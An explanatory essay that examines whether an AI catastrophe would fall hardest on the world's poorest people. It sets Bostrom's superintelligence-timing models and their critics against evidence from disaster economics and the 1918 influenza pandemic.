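# Would an AI catastrophe fall hardest on today's worst-off?

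## What does it mean to say that an AI catastrophe would fall hardest on the worst-off?

Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build systems that match or surpass people at most mental work. People disagree about how fast these companies should go, and part of the disagreement concerns the poor and the sick. Advocates of speed argue that if advanced AI brings cures, cheap expertise and economic growth, people who are ill, hungry or close to death have the most to gain from it and the most to lose by waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the old, the sick and the poor among those who should want an earlier launch.

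The reply accepts much of this but adds that if AI causes a disaster, the same people will have to live through it, with less money and thinner public services to fall back on. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) expect the effects of such systems to fall disproportionately on poorer countries with long-standing weaknesses, such as feeble state institutions, recurring armed conflict and economies that depend on exporting the products of cheap labour. If they are right, developing AI quickly might bring the poor both a larger benefit and a larger danger.

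Whether an AI catastrophe would fall hardest on the worst-off is partly a question of fact. But "worst-off", "hardest" and "catastrophe" each have more than one meaning, and the answer can change from yes to no depending on which meanings we use.

### Who are the worst-off?

The worst-off are the people with the lowest well-being. Statisticians cannot observe well-being directly, so they usually measure income instead. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) gives the standard definition, which is that people are in extreme poverty if they live below the international poverty line, currently $3 per person per day. Households at that level often cannot meet basic needs such as food and shelter. The $3 figure dates from a June 2025 update described by Our World in Data. It uses 2021 purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences so that $3 buys roughly the same amount everywhere.

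The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts 811 million people, or one in ten, below the extreme poverty line in 2026. The World Bank's *Poverty* overview puts the 1990 figure at around 2.3 billion. Most of that decline happened years ago, and the rate has not changed since 2019. The Bank projects that by 2030, 87 percent of the extreme poor will live in Sub-Saharan Africa, in places affected by fragility and conflict, or in both.

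More people count as worst-off under other measures. The United Nations Development Programme and an Oxford research centre publish an index that combines hardships such as hunger, missed schooling, bad housing and a lack of electricity. The Straits Times, in *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026), gives their latest count as 1.2 billion people in acute poverty, more than half of them children. Only 13 of the 108 countries in that edition had new data, so the total is a better guide than the year-on-year change.

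Measuring by income also leaves out some of the worst-off. A well-paid engineer with an untreatable cancer is badly off, and so is a shopkeeper who has savings but lives on a street that an army is shelling. So are children who will die young. *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026), a joint release by the World Health Organization and other UN bodies, estimates that 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, 2.3 million of them newborns. Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 58 percent of these deaths and Southern Asia for 25 percent. Children in fragile and conflict-affected countries are nearly three times as likely to die before five as children elsewhere. Cheap, proven treatments could prevent most of the deaths.

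These groups overlap, but which of them counts as worst-off depends on whether the term refers to a person's present condition or their whole life. The dispute about AI tends to skip this question. A retired dentist of 82 in a rich country, in severe pain and with weeks to live, is among the worst-off people alive by present condition, but she has had about eighty good years, which is more than most people get. A two-year-old in northern Nigeria who will die of malaria at four may be healthy today, but hardly anyone has less over a whole life. A man of thirty who lives on $2.50 a day does badly by both measures, though he has already had far more life than the child will get.

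Whether we judge people by their present condition or by their whole lives matters for the case for speed. Old people are among the worst-off by present condition, but many of them are not if we consider whole lives. Children at risk of early death then rank as the worst-off. However, children who will die before the age of five in 2032 or later have not been born yet, so an argument about *today's* worst-off leaves them out. Anyone who cites child mortality as a reason for speed (or for caution) has to decide whether to count them.

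### Four meanings of "hardest"

Suppose that the worst-off have been identified. A disaster might still hit them "hardest" in at least four senses:

- They have a higher chance of dying.
- They lose a larger share of their income.
- They lose more well-being.
- They take longer to recover.

These four can differ, though people often confuse them because they seem to agree in many familiar disasters. Suppose a cyberattack, planned with the help of AI, knocks out a country's power grid and payment systems for several weeks. The invented numbers below compare a farmer who grows much of her own food with an office worker in the capital who relies on lifts, pumped water, card payments and a hospital full of machines.

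| | Farmer on $3 a day | Office worker on $90 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Income lost at first | 20% ($0.60 a day) | 40% ($36 a day) |
| What the loss means | Fewer meals | Savings gone, a smaller flat |
| Time to regain the old income | 5 years | 1 year |

The office worker is more likely to die and loses a larger share of income, but the farmer has a harder time recovering, perhaps because she had to sell her ox and eat her seed.

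It is harder to say who has lost more well-being. Most people will feel that missed meals are worse than a smaller flat. But a common convention in economics treats well-being as rising with the logarithm of income, which makes equal percentage losses equally bad. By that convention the office worker, who lost a larger share of income, has lost more well-being. The farmer has lost more only if extra income matters even more at the bottom than the logarithm implies, which is quite plausible for someone on the edge of hunger. Any claim about who loses the most well-being therefore depends on an assumption about how much income matters at different levels.

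The income comparison also depends on the period measured. Suppose each person's income stays at its reduced level until the recovery date. The office worker then loses 40 percent of one year's income, while the farmer loses 20 percent of five years' income, or one full year's worth. The same disaster therefore hits the office worker harder over the first month and the farmer harder over five years.

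Comparing whole countries raises a similar problem. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) compare how a $200 billion loss would affect Kenya and the United Kingdom. The loss would equal about 150 percent of Kenya's annual output and 20 times its $10 billion in foreign reserves. They think it could lead to a currency collapse and a bailout lasting decades. For the UK, the loss would equal about 6 percent of annual output. Reserves of $175 billion would cover most of it, and the government could borrow the rest.

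The contrast comes partly from holding the dollar loss fixed. The UK's economy is about 28 times the size of Kenya's, so the same sum is a far larger share of what Kenya has to lose. If both countries instead lost 5 percent of a year's output, Kenya would lose $6.5 billion, which its reserves could cover, and the UK would lose $180 billion, which its reserves could not quite cover. The UK's advantage would then be its insurance and cheap credit. So the comparison is good evidence that a poor country recovers more slowly from a loss of a given size, but it is little help in judging whether a poor country would suffer a loss of that size.

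How much each loss should count is a moral question. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of a given size, measured in well-being, matters more the worse off the recipient is. This goes beyond the familiar point that a dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. If the same treatment would relieve two patients of the same amount of pain, the patient whose life goes worse has the stronger claim to it. Likewise, a loss of a given size matters more when it falls on someone worse off. Prioritarians care how badly off someone is regardless of what other people have, which distinguishes their view from a concern for equality. Both sides of the AI dispute can appeal to prioritarianism, one by stressing a cure that reaches the poor and the other by stressing a famine that AI helps to cause. Bostrom thinks it favours an earlier launch.

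### From severe harm to extinction

A catastrophe is sudden harm on a very large scale that leaves survivors. Extinction is the death of every human being. The range of harm between an ordinary accident and extinction is enormous, and lawmakers, companies and researchers have set very different thresholds within it. Ireri and colleagues collect several of these thresholds and add their own.

| Who draws the line | Deaths or grave injuries | Or economic damage |
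|---|---|---|
| California's SB-53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands | 5% of a country's GDP |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Researchers on global catastrophe | 10 million deaths; on other definitions, 10% or 25% of humanity | $10 trillion |

A fixed dollar threshold can exclude economic disasters in poor countries. São Tomé and Príncipe has a GDP of about $822 million, so the 5 percent rule puts its threshold at roughly $40 million. The companies' threshold of $200 billion is more than 240 times the country's annual output, so its whole economy could fail without the damage coming close to that figure. Ireri and colleagues chose 5 percent as a level from which a country would probably recover but which still excludes lesser harms, and they concede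 that the exact figure is debatable.

A rule that measures losses as a share of GDP, though designed to count losses in poor countries, can still overlook the poorest people in them because they contribute little to GDP. If the poorest tenth of a country earns 2 percent of national income, that tenth could lose all its income and GDP would fall by only 2 percent. The threshold on deaths would catch the worst such cases, but not mass destitution that people survive.

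Ireri and colleagues add two conditions. First, the harm must come quickly, with thousands of casualties over months or hundreds within weeks. A thousand deaths spread over a decade would not count, because, they reason, societies can usually manage slow harm better than sudden harm. Second, it must be harm that would not have happened without frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

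Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, would object to that restriction. They argue that autonomous weapons, the loss of outsourced jobs and electronic waste already threaten people in poorer countries with harm comparable in magnitude and moral significance to the feared arrival of a hostile superintelligence. Their complaint that people in rich countries decide which dangers count has some merit, as the São Tomé figures suggest. The claim of comparable magnitude is much harder to accept. They give no estimate of deaths or losses to support it, and a call-centre worker who loses her job can, with help, find another.

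The word "existential" adds to the confusion. In Bostrom's older definition, an existential risk threatens either to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential, so the term covers some outcomes with survivors. This matters for the question of who suffers most, because if everyone dies, rich and poor have the same chance of dying, and there are no incomes or recovery times to compare. People could still differ in how much good life they lose, but the poor would not necessarily lose more.

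### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Why would the same event do more harm in one place than in another? Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, borrow an answer from the study of natural disasters. They treat risk as a product:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the source of danger, such as an earthquake. Exposure refers to the people and systems it reaches, and vulnerability refers to the weaknesses that allow it to harm them. A town on the fault line is exposed to the earthquake, and it is vulnerable if its buildings would collapse. Moving the town or strengthening its buildings reduces the risk, even though the earthquake is just as strong.

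Liu and colleagues apply this to threats against humanity as a whole. They criticize researchers for concentrating on spectacular hazards and neglecting the weaknesses that might let a smaller shock bring a society down. Many of those weaknesses are omissions, such as a warning system that nobody built or the lack of an institution to coordinate a response. They grant that vulnerability and exposure would hardly matter for some extreme hazards, and give the example of a physics experiment that makes the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. People disagree over the reply in large part because they disagree about whether an AI system beyond human control belongs in that class.

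The three factors help explain outcomes in ordinary cases. Ireri and colleagues give the example of the Global Malaria Eradication Program, which the World Health Organization led from 1955. The campaign used much the same strategy everywhere and succeeded in many regions, but it failed in Africa, where the disease was widespread and health systems were too weak to treat existing patients while money went to eradication. The hazard was the same, and the outcome depended on the other two factors.

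Resilience, which is closely related to vulnerability, is the capacity to limit the loss of well-being from a shock and to recover from it. Savings, clinics, insurance and a government that can borrow all help. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* page reports that 3.8 billion people have no social protection, meaning no pension, unemployment benefit or similar public support.

Hazard, vulnerability and exposure have no agreed units, so the formula is more a checklist than a calculation. But because it multiplies the three, high vulnerability produces little risk when exposure is close to zero, and it is much easier to argue that poor people are more vulnerable than that they are more exposed. A village without reliable electricity has little to lose when an AI system that runs the grid fails, but it can still suffer from an engineered virus or a jump in the price of imported grain.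 Exposure therefore has to be checked separately for each hazard, and it changes as AI spreads. In January 2026, as Ireri and colleagues note, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary healthcare clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. If the tools work, patients there will get better care, but their clinics will also come to depend on systems that can fail.

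## Why might the worst-off gain from moving fast?

The case for moving fast starts with the roughly 170,000 people who die each day. Bostrom argues that superintelligence, or AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work, could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He thinks building it is more like a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. The operation might kill her, but without it she will die fairly soon anyway, and if it works she gets many more years in better health.

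Bostrom asks what this implies for people alive today. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction is bad because it would kill about eight billion people, and the loss of all later generations doesn't make it worse. He does not claim that this is the right view all things considered, but his results depend heavily on it.

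### How much risk would be worth taking?

Suppose the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. If it succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine can hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, and someone who faced that risk forever would live about 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

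Call the probability of failure x. Launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years and never launching gives 40, so launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

In this model, the 97 percent is the break-even risk, the probability of extinction at which the expected gain from launching equals the expected loss.

The threshold is so high because success is assumed to add so many years of life. If it added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the break-even risk would fall to 33 percent. Bostrom also posted the paper on LessWrong, an online forum, and concedes in the comments there that he picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

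The general version of the formula includes the quality of life as well as its length. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch and m₁ the chance after a successful one. Let q₀ and q₁ be how good a year of life is before and after. Someone with a constant yearly chance m of dying can expect 1/m more years (a 2.5 percent chance gives 40), so launching is worth it if

(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀

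x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Bostrom's break-even risks for six cases are as follows.

| Life expectancy after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

These figures give a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as a year now, but many people care less about the distant future. At a modest discount of 3 percent a year, 40 expected years count as 18, and 1,400 count as 33. The break-even risk then drops from 97 percent to 44 percent, or to 72 percent if life after success is twice as good.

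Risk aversion lowers the acceptable risk further, from 72 percent to about 61 percent. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately. Bostrom models this reluctance by giving each extra year less weight the more years a person already has, and he takes the strength of the effect from studies in health economics. The 97 percent figure therefore depends heavily on its assumptions, but someone who cares only about existing people and believes the promised benefits are real could still accept a very large risk.

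### What waiting costs, and for whom

A choice between now and never is unrealistic, because people could also launch later, when safety research has made success more likely. The cost is that some of them will die while they wait. Bostrom assumes that safety work shrinks the risk of extinction by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk today is p₀ and it shrinks at a continuous rate r, the delay that maximises life expectancy is

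t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number.

If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But the average person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that had an 80 percent chance of working, which is also a loss of 2 percentage points. The two almost cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months. If the initial risk is 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years. But if safety work cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, it is best to launch immediately even at 50 percent, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

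These results are for the average person. One commenter on LessWrong calculated that, in the 20 percent case, an 11-year delay would reduce the average person's life expectancy by only about a tenth, while the risk of extinction would fall to about 6 percent. But in the same model, the loss from delay differs greatly between people with more and less time left to live.

| Years left without superintelligence | Expected years if launched now | Expected years if launched in 11 years |
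|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,120 | 150 |
| 40 | 1,120 | 1,006 |
| 60 | 1,120 | 1,102 |

A person with five years left loses nearly all the benefit if the launch is delayed, because she will probably die before it happens, while someone with 60 years left loses almost nothing. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, an immediate launch is best for the person with five years left as long as the initial risk is no higher than 65 percent. That limit is 19 percent for the average person and 13 percent for the person with 60 years left.

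I find it hard to fault this part of the argument on its own terms.

It covers anyone close to death whom nothing else will save, such as the 82-year-old dentist with weeks to live or a two-year-old with a fatal disease.

Based on his fuller models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until developers have a system they could release, then pausing for some months, or at most a few years, before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after that point, because developers can then test the real system. He also notes that falling death rates would make waiting less harmful. If the rate of age-related decline were about to drop by 90 percent, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

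### Do the poor have less to lose?

Bostrom gives two reasons why the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch. The worse-off have "less to lose and more to gain", and the old and sick cannot wait for better odds. Prioritarianism strengthens the conclusion. If the people who benefit from an early launch are also the worst-off, then giving their interests extra weight brings the best date forward. (How to apply that weight when the outcome is uncertain is a separate dispute.)

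The inability to wait explains why the dying should want speed, but it does not cover a healthy 25-year-old in extreme poverty. Her case has to rest on how much better her life could become. With a 3 percent discount rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's model gives these limits for an immediate launch:

- 15 percent for someone whose life would be longer but no better
- 25 percent for someone whose life would become twice as good
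- 32 percent for someone whose life would become ten times as good

Poverty can therefore roughly double the risk that a person should accept, but not much more than double it. The limit never rises above 34 percent, however good life after success might be, because a better future also gives people more reason to make sure they reach it, and above 34 percent a short wait improves their chances.

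Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, and so are less able to wait, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap narrows when we average the remaining years of everyone alive, he writes, but it does not close or reverse.

Bostrom cites two demographic papers for this but gives no figures, and the claim is doubtful. Suppose the typical person in a poor country is 18 and can expect to reach 65, while the typical person in an ageing rich country is 48 and can expect to reach 86. These ages are invented but plausible, and they leave the poorer person with 47 more years and the richer one with 38. This matters little to his argument. In the simple timing model, without discounting, the limit for an immediate launch would be 16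 percent for the poorer person and 19 percent for the richer one. The poor might have slightly more reason to wait because of their age, but the effect of a better life could easily outweigh that.

### Is a long life an advantage?

So far, "the worst-off" has meant the people whose present condition is worst. Prioritarians who look at whole lives need to decide how the length of a life affects how well off someone is. Bostrom considers four answers.

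| What makes a person better off | Who gets more weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer life in total | People who will die young | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Reaching about 70, with little gain after that | People who may not reach 70 | Much later |

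Bostrom rejects the view that only the years someone has already lived matter. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to the drug just because he has lived for less time. Bostrom thinks it more plausible that their claims are equal, as they are if the total length of a life is what matters.

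Bostrom argues that counting total years of life favours speed in rich countries. The people there with the shortest expected lives are around 80, and they want an early launch. Young people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress, and people who have reached 100 have already had very long lives. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the pattern, because newborns have short expected lives, young adults have longer ones, and older adults have shorter ones again. Bostrom acknowledges that the overall effect is not obvious without a detailed analysis. This is a significant gap in an argument about the worst-off, since most of the people with the shortest lives are born in poor countries.

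Bostrom calls the last answer in the table the "full cup" view. On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but someone who lives much longer than that is not much better off. This lengthens the best delay, because success is less valuable when the extra centuries count for little. Young people also get more weight, because a failed early launch would stop them from reaching 70. Old people have little to lose from a failed launch, but they also have less of a claim to priority.

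Even on the full cup view, not every young person should want delay. A child who will die next year of an incurable disease is as badly off as anyone, and delay would not help her. The view favours delay for young people who would probably reach 70 if AI did not kill them first.

Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with the pain, illness and loneliness that often come with it. If AI could restore an 80-year-old to full health, he sees no reason why her next 20 years would be worth less than anyone else's. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This suggests that they valued staying alive very highly.

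This is good evidence that life after 70 can be worth a lot to the person living it, but it doesn't show who should have priority. Someone can agree that another decade would be just as good for an 80-year-old as for a 20-year-old and still think the 20-year-old has the stronger claim, because he has had so much less life.

### Why a low income can make risk look worthwhile

The economist Charles Jones offers another reason why poor and rich people might disagree about risk. In 2007, he and Robert Hall pointed out that as a society gets richer, extra consumption adds less and less to well-being, while extra years of life remain valuable. Richer societies therefore spend a larger share of their income on health, and in this sense safety is a luxury good.

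Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. In Bostrom's summary of the model, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner who wants to maximise total well-being chooses how long to run it. That choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, growth soon stops being worth the risk. The planner can accept far more risk if AI also reduces death rates, since AI then provides extra years of life as well as extra goods.

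Jones's planner chooses for society as a whole, but the same logic applies to individuals. Suppose the farmer on $3 a day and the office worker on $90 are each offered a gamble in which AI either permanently doubles their income or kills them. Suppose also that well-being rises with the logarithm of income and that a life on $1 a day has a value of zero. Doubling their incomes then adds the same amount to each person's well-being, but the office worker has about four times as much to lose. The farmer should accept a risk of death of up to 39 percent, and the office worker up to 13 percent.

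If extra income loses its value faster than the logarithm implies, the farmer and the office worker should both be more careful, but the gap between them widens. In one standard version, well-being depends on one minus the inverse of income, and the limits are 20 percent for the farmer and 0.6 percent for the office worker.

The argument is uncomfortable because the farmer seems willing to gamble only when the calculation treats a year of her life as containing a quarter as much well-being as a year of the office worker's. That ratio depends on the income at which a life is assumed to have zero value, and nobody knows what that income is. If it is 10 cents a day instead of $1, the limits under the logarithm move much closer together, to 17 percent and 9 percent.

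How much risk the farmer should accept also depends on her income doubling. If AI raised her income by only a tenth while doubling the office worker's, the farmer should accept a risk of no more than 8 percent, which is less than the office worker should accept.

### Who would get the benefits?

Bostrom assumes in his formulas that the benefits of success reach everyone. A LessWrong commenter, smith sfu ca, asks why we should expect this, since rich people or rich countries might keep the new treatments for themselves. If the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires were the only people to live for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, a gain of less than five hours. People with no prospect of receiving the treatments should accept no risk for the sake of developing them.

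Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of a leading AI country might gain more than others, but he leaves this outside the scope of his paper on the timing of superintelligence. This is a serious omission for the worst-off, because most of the young children who die today lack access to cheap treatments that already exist, and a new cure would not by itself reach children like them. Advocates of speed can answer that superintelligence would make everything so cheap that access would no longer be a problem. They might be right, but the argument that the poor would gain from speed then depends on a further prediction about politics and distribution.

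Another LessWrong commenter worries that if powerful people succeed in making AI obey them, everyone else might live in permanent servitude. In Bostrom's models the worst outcome is death, which has a value of zero, so a person with a bad life has little to lose. If AI could make her life worse than death, or just worse than it is now, she would have more to lose than she does in the models.

### Should anyone make this choice for the poor?

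In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has long written about AI risk, objects to Bostrom's whole approach. He says that Bostrom counts only existing people and considers their well-being while mostly ignoring their preferences. Many people care about what happens to humanity after they die. Häggström expects that an average person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and he doubts that they would accept even 1 percent.

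He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree might be too much to ask, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This criticism is especially strong when the argument appeals to the interests of the poor. Nobody has asked the farmer in the example whether she would accept the 39 percent risk of death that, according to a formula, she should accept. Bostrom notes that what people say they want may differ from what his models imply, for instance because they care about their grandchildren or have different beliefs about the risk.

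Bostrom answered similar complaints on LessWrong. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may form part of a more plausible view and so is worth exploring on its own. He added that we can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who ought to make it. Häggström regards the first reply as a way to avoid responsibility, since Bostrom can always say he was only working out the implications of an assumption.

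Bostrom's defence is reasonable, since philosophers often examine one assumption at a time and he states his clearly. But because his argument leaves out future generations, unequal access and consent, it cannot show that the world should move quickly, even if it shows that many people now alive have a strong interest in speed.

### Who would die?

In a footnote, Bostrom says we can read his risk figure more generally, as the expected fraction of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that, in the simple model, this makes a 97 percent chance that everyone dies equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. The commenter argues that the first is even worse if we care at all about future generations, because there might be no survivors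 to have children.

Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. The simple model only shows that life expectancy would rise. It ignores distribution and risk aversion, so he goes on to build more complicated ones. He also said that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. A lottery also gives people equal chances but radically unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to.

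The commenter answered that the problem remains in the later models, because launching at a high risk can be best in those too. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch in the basic timing model is when the risk has fallen to 32 percent.

The footnote matters even if we set aside the comparison with deliberate killing, because it allows for disasters that some people survive. A 20 percent chance that everyone dies is as dangerous for each individual as a disaster that is certain to kill a random fifth of humanity. But if the disaster killed the poorest fifth, their risk would be 100 percent and everyone else's would be zero, while Bostrom's figure would still be 20 percent. When he argues that the poor have less to lose, Bostrom assumes that they face the same chance of dying as everyone else, which is true of extinction but might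 not be true of a disaster with survivors.

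## Have past disasters and pandemics hit the poor hardest?

No AI-caused disaster on the scale at issue has happened yet, so evidence on whether the poor would suffer most from one has to come from other disasters. The record of floods, earthquakes, influenza and plague mostly supports the reply to Bostrom, though there are some famous exceptions. The reasons poor people did worse matter as much as the fact that they did, because an AI catastrophe might not work the same way. Nearly all of this evidence measures people's present condition, usually by income or consumption, and some of it defines the poor as the bottom fifth of each country.

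### Why the same loss costs a poor household more

Take one person who lives on $3 a day and another who lives on $60, and suppose that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption. If each of them loses $1 a day, their losses of well-being are

ln 3 − ln 2 ≈ 0.405

ln 60 − ln 59 ≈ 0.0168

so the poorer person loses about 24 times as much. If each loses a third of what they consume, both lose the same amount of well-being (ln 1.5, or 0.405 again).

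The elasticity of marginal utility measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility has an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is higher, a poorer person loses more welfare than a richer person from the same percentage loss of consumption.

| Elasticity | Ratio of well-being losses ($3 person to $60 person) if each loses $1 a day | Ratio if each loses a third |
|---|---|---|
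| 1 (logarithm) | 24 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 119 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 590 | 20 |

The table starts from a given loss of consumption. A poor household also tends to turn a given loss of money or property into a larger or longer loss of consumption, because it has few ways to spread the damage over time. Suppose a flood costs the person on $3 a day $60, or two-thirds of a month's income. If she has no savings and nobody will lend to her, she lives on $1 a day for that month. If she could spread the loss over a year, she would live on about $2.83 a day. Measured by the logarithm of consumption, her total loss of well-being is 60 percent larger when the $60 loss falls in one month than when she spreads it over the year.

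Many poor families keep their savings in animals and buildings, which a flood may carry off. Selling the surviving animals brings in little if the whole district is selling at the same time, and the family also loses the income from them. *Unbreakable*, a World Bank study of natural disasters (Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues, 2017), cites evidence that after the Ethiopian famine of 1984–85, most households with few assets needed a decade to rebuild their herds.

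Some of the damage lasts after the household has recovered. Families that run out of money take children out of school or stop paying for health care. Child labour became more than 7 percent more likely in the parts of Guatemala that Storm Stan struck. Ethiopian children who were under three at the height of the famine were less likely to finish primary school, which cost them about 3 percent of their income. In Peru, a 1970 earthquake affected the schooling of children whose mothers had lived through it as newborns.

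The risk of disaster lowers poor people's incomes even in years when no disaster happens. A smallholder who cannot afford to lose one harvest plants a safe crop with a low yield, and so earns less even in good weather. Outside help often fails to make up the difference. Hallegatte and colleagues report that after the 2011 floods and landslides in Nepal, almost nine in ten well-off people asked the government for help, but only 6 percent of the very poor did.

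These findings cover different shocks in different countries, so they are of little use for judging how large the problem is worldwide. Hallegatte and colleagues built a model to estimate that.

### From lost property to lost well-being

Reports of disasters usually give the value of the property destroyed. This misses most poor people, who own very little. Hallegatte and colleagues therefore estimate the loss of well-being too, and define a country's socioeconomic resilience as the ratio between the two:

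resilience = asset losses ÷ well-being losses

The well-being loss is expressed in money, as the fall in national consumption that would do the same harm if the whole population shared it optimally. If resilience is 50 percent, a disaster that destroys $1 of property does as much harm as an optimally shared $2 fall in consumption.

The 2005 floods in Mumbai destroyed property worth 35 billion rupees. Hallegatte and colleagues estimate that this reduced people's consumption by 39 billion rupees. They first estimate how much income people lost, which depends on how they earned it. A herder who loses a third of his animals loses about a third of the income from them, while a pensioner still gets her pension. The researchers then subtract the losses that savings, remittances and government aid made up for.

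Poor households were 71 percent more likely than the average household to have had their homes flooded, and poor flood victims lost about 60 percent more, relative to their wealth, than other victims. In the model, their losses equal about 11 percent of their earlier consumption, compared with 8 percent for better-off victims. With an elasticity of 1.5, the harm to well-being comes to about 60 billion rupees, and the city's resilience is 57 percent.

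For the global estimate, Hallegatte and colleagues apply the same steps to floods, storms, earthquakes and tsunamis in 117 countries with 92 percent of the world's population. They treat the poorest fifth of people in each country separately from everyone else.

| Average yearly losses | Asset losses | Well-being losses |
|---|---|---|
| All 117 countries | $327 billion | $520 billion |
| Share borne by the poorest fifth | 11% | 47% |

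The poorest fifth lose about $36 billion of property a year and the equivalent of about $244 billion in well-being, or almost $7 of well-being for each dollar of property. For everyone else, the figure is about 95 cents. The poorest fifth therefore account for the entire gap between total property losses of $327 billion and total well-being losses of $520 billion.

The 47 percent figure depends partly on the choice of 1.5 for the elasticity. Hallegatte and colleagues say this is a normative choice, and that a higher value gives more importance to the poor. A lower value would shrink the 47 percent. But the Mumbai surveys found that poor people were more likely to be flooded and lost a larger share of what they had, and those findings don't depend on the elasticity.

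Senegal is one exception to the pattern. Poor people there are less exposed to floods than others are, and their buildings are not much weaker, so the country's resilience is 76 percent, about the same as Germany's. This doesn't mean that Senegal copes as well as Germany. In both countries, $100 of destroyed property does as much harm as a loss of about $130 shared across the population, but $130 is more than 40 days' average income in Senegal and little more than one day's in Germany. Because the resilience measure mainly compares people within a country, rather than poor countries with rich ones, it probably understates the share of harm that falls on the world's poorest people.

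The estimates leave out deaths and injuries, drought, and the effect of disasters on food prices. These are serious omissions for a study of catastrophes, where deaths might be most of the harm. But the available figures on deaths also suggest that disasters hit the poor harder. Between 1980 and 2011, low-income countries had 9 percent of the recorded disasters and 48 percent of the deaths.

*Unbreakable* also estimates, from surveys of 1.4 million households in 89 countries, that 26 million fewer people would be in extreme poverty if no natural disaster happened for a year. Extreme poverty at the time meant living on less than $1.90 a day.

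In the model, making poor people 10 percent wealthier raises asset losses by $3 billion a year, because there is more to destroy, but reduces well-being losses by $500 million, because people cope better. This supports the advocates of speed, because growth that reaches the poor helps protect them. The effect is small, though, at about a tenth of 1 percent of total disaster losses.

### Influenza in 1918

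Pandemics can kill without destroying property, so the evidence on floods might not apply to them. The best historical test is the influenza pandemic of 1918–20, which killed somewhere between 20 and 100 million people. In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006) looked for places with good death registers from the time. They found enough data for 27 countries, 24 US states and nine Indian provinces, according to a summary by NEJM. They estimated the pandemic's death toll by comparing death rates in the pandemic years with those just before and after.

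On average, the countries lost about 1 percent of their population, but the death rate varied more than thirtyfold between populations. Income per head explained a large part of the variation. Murray and colleagues then used the relationship between income, latitude and mortality to estimate that a similar virus in 2004 would have killed 62 million people, with a range of 51 to 81 million. They estimated that 96 percent of the deaths would have been in the developing world.

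Most people live in the developing world, so a large share of deaths would occur there even if everyone faced the same risk. But if it held five-sixths of humanity in 2004, the figures imply that a person there was nearly five times as likely to die as someone in a rich country.

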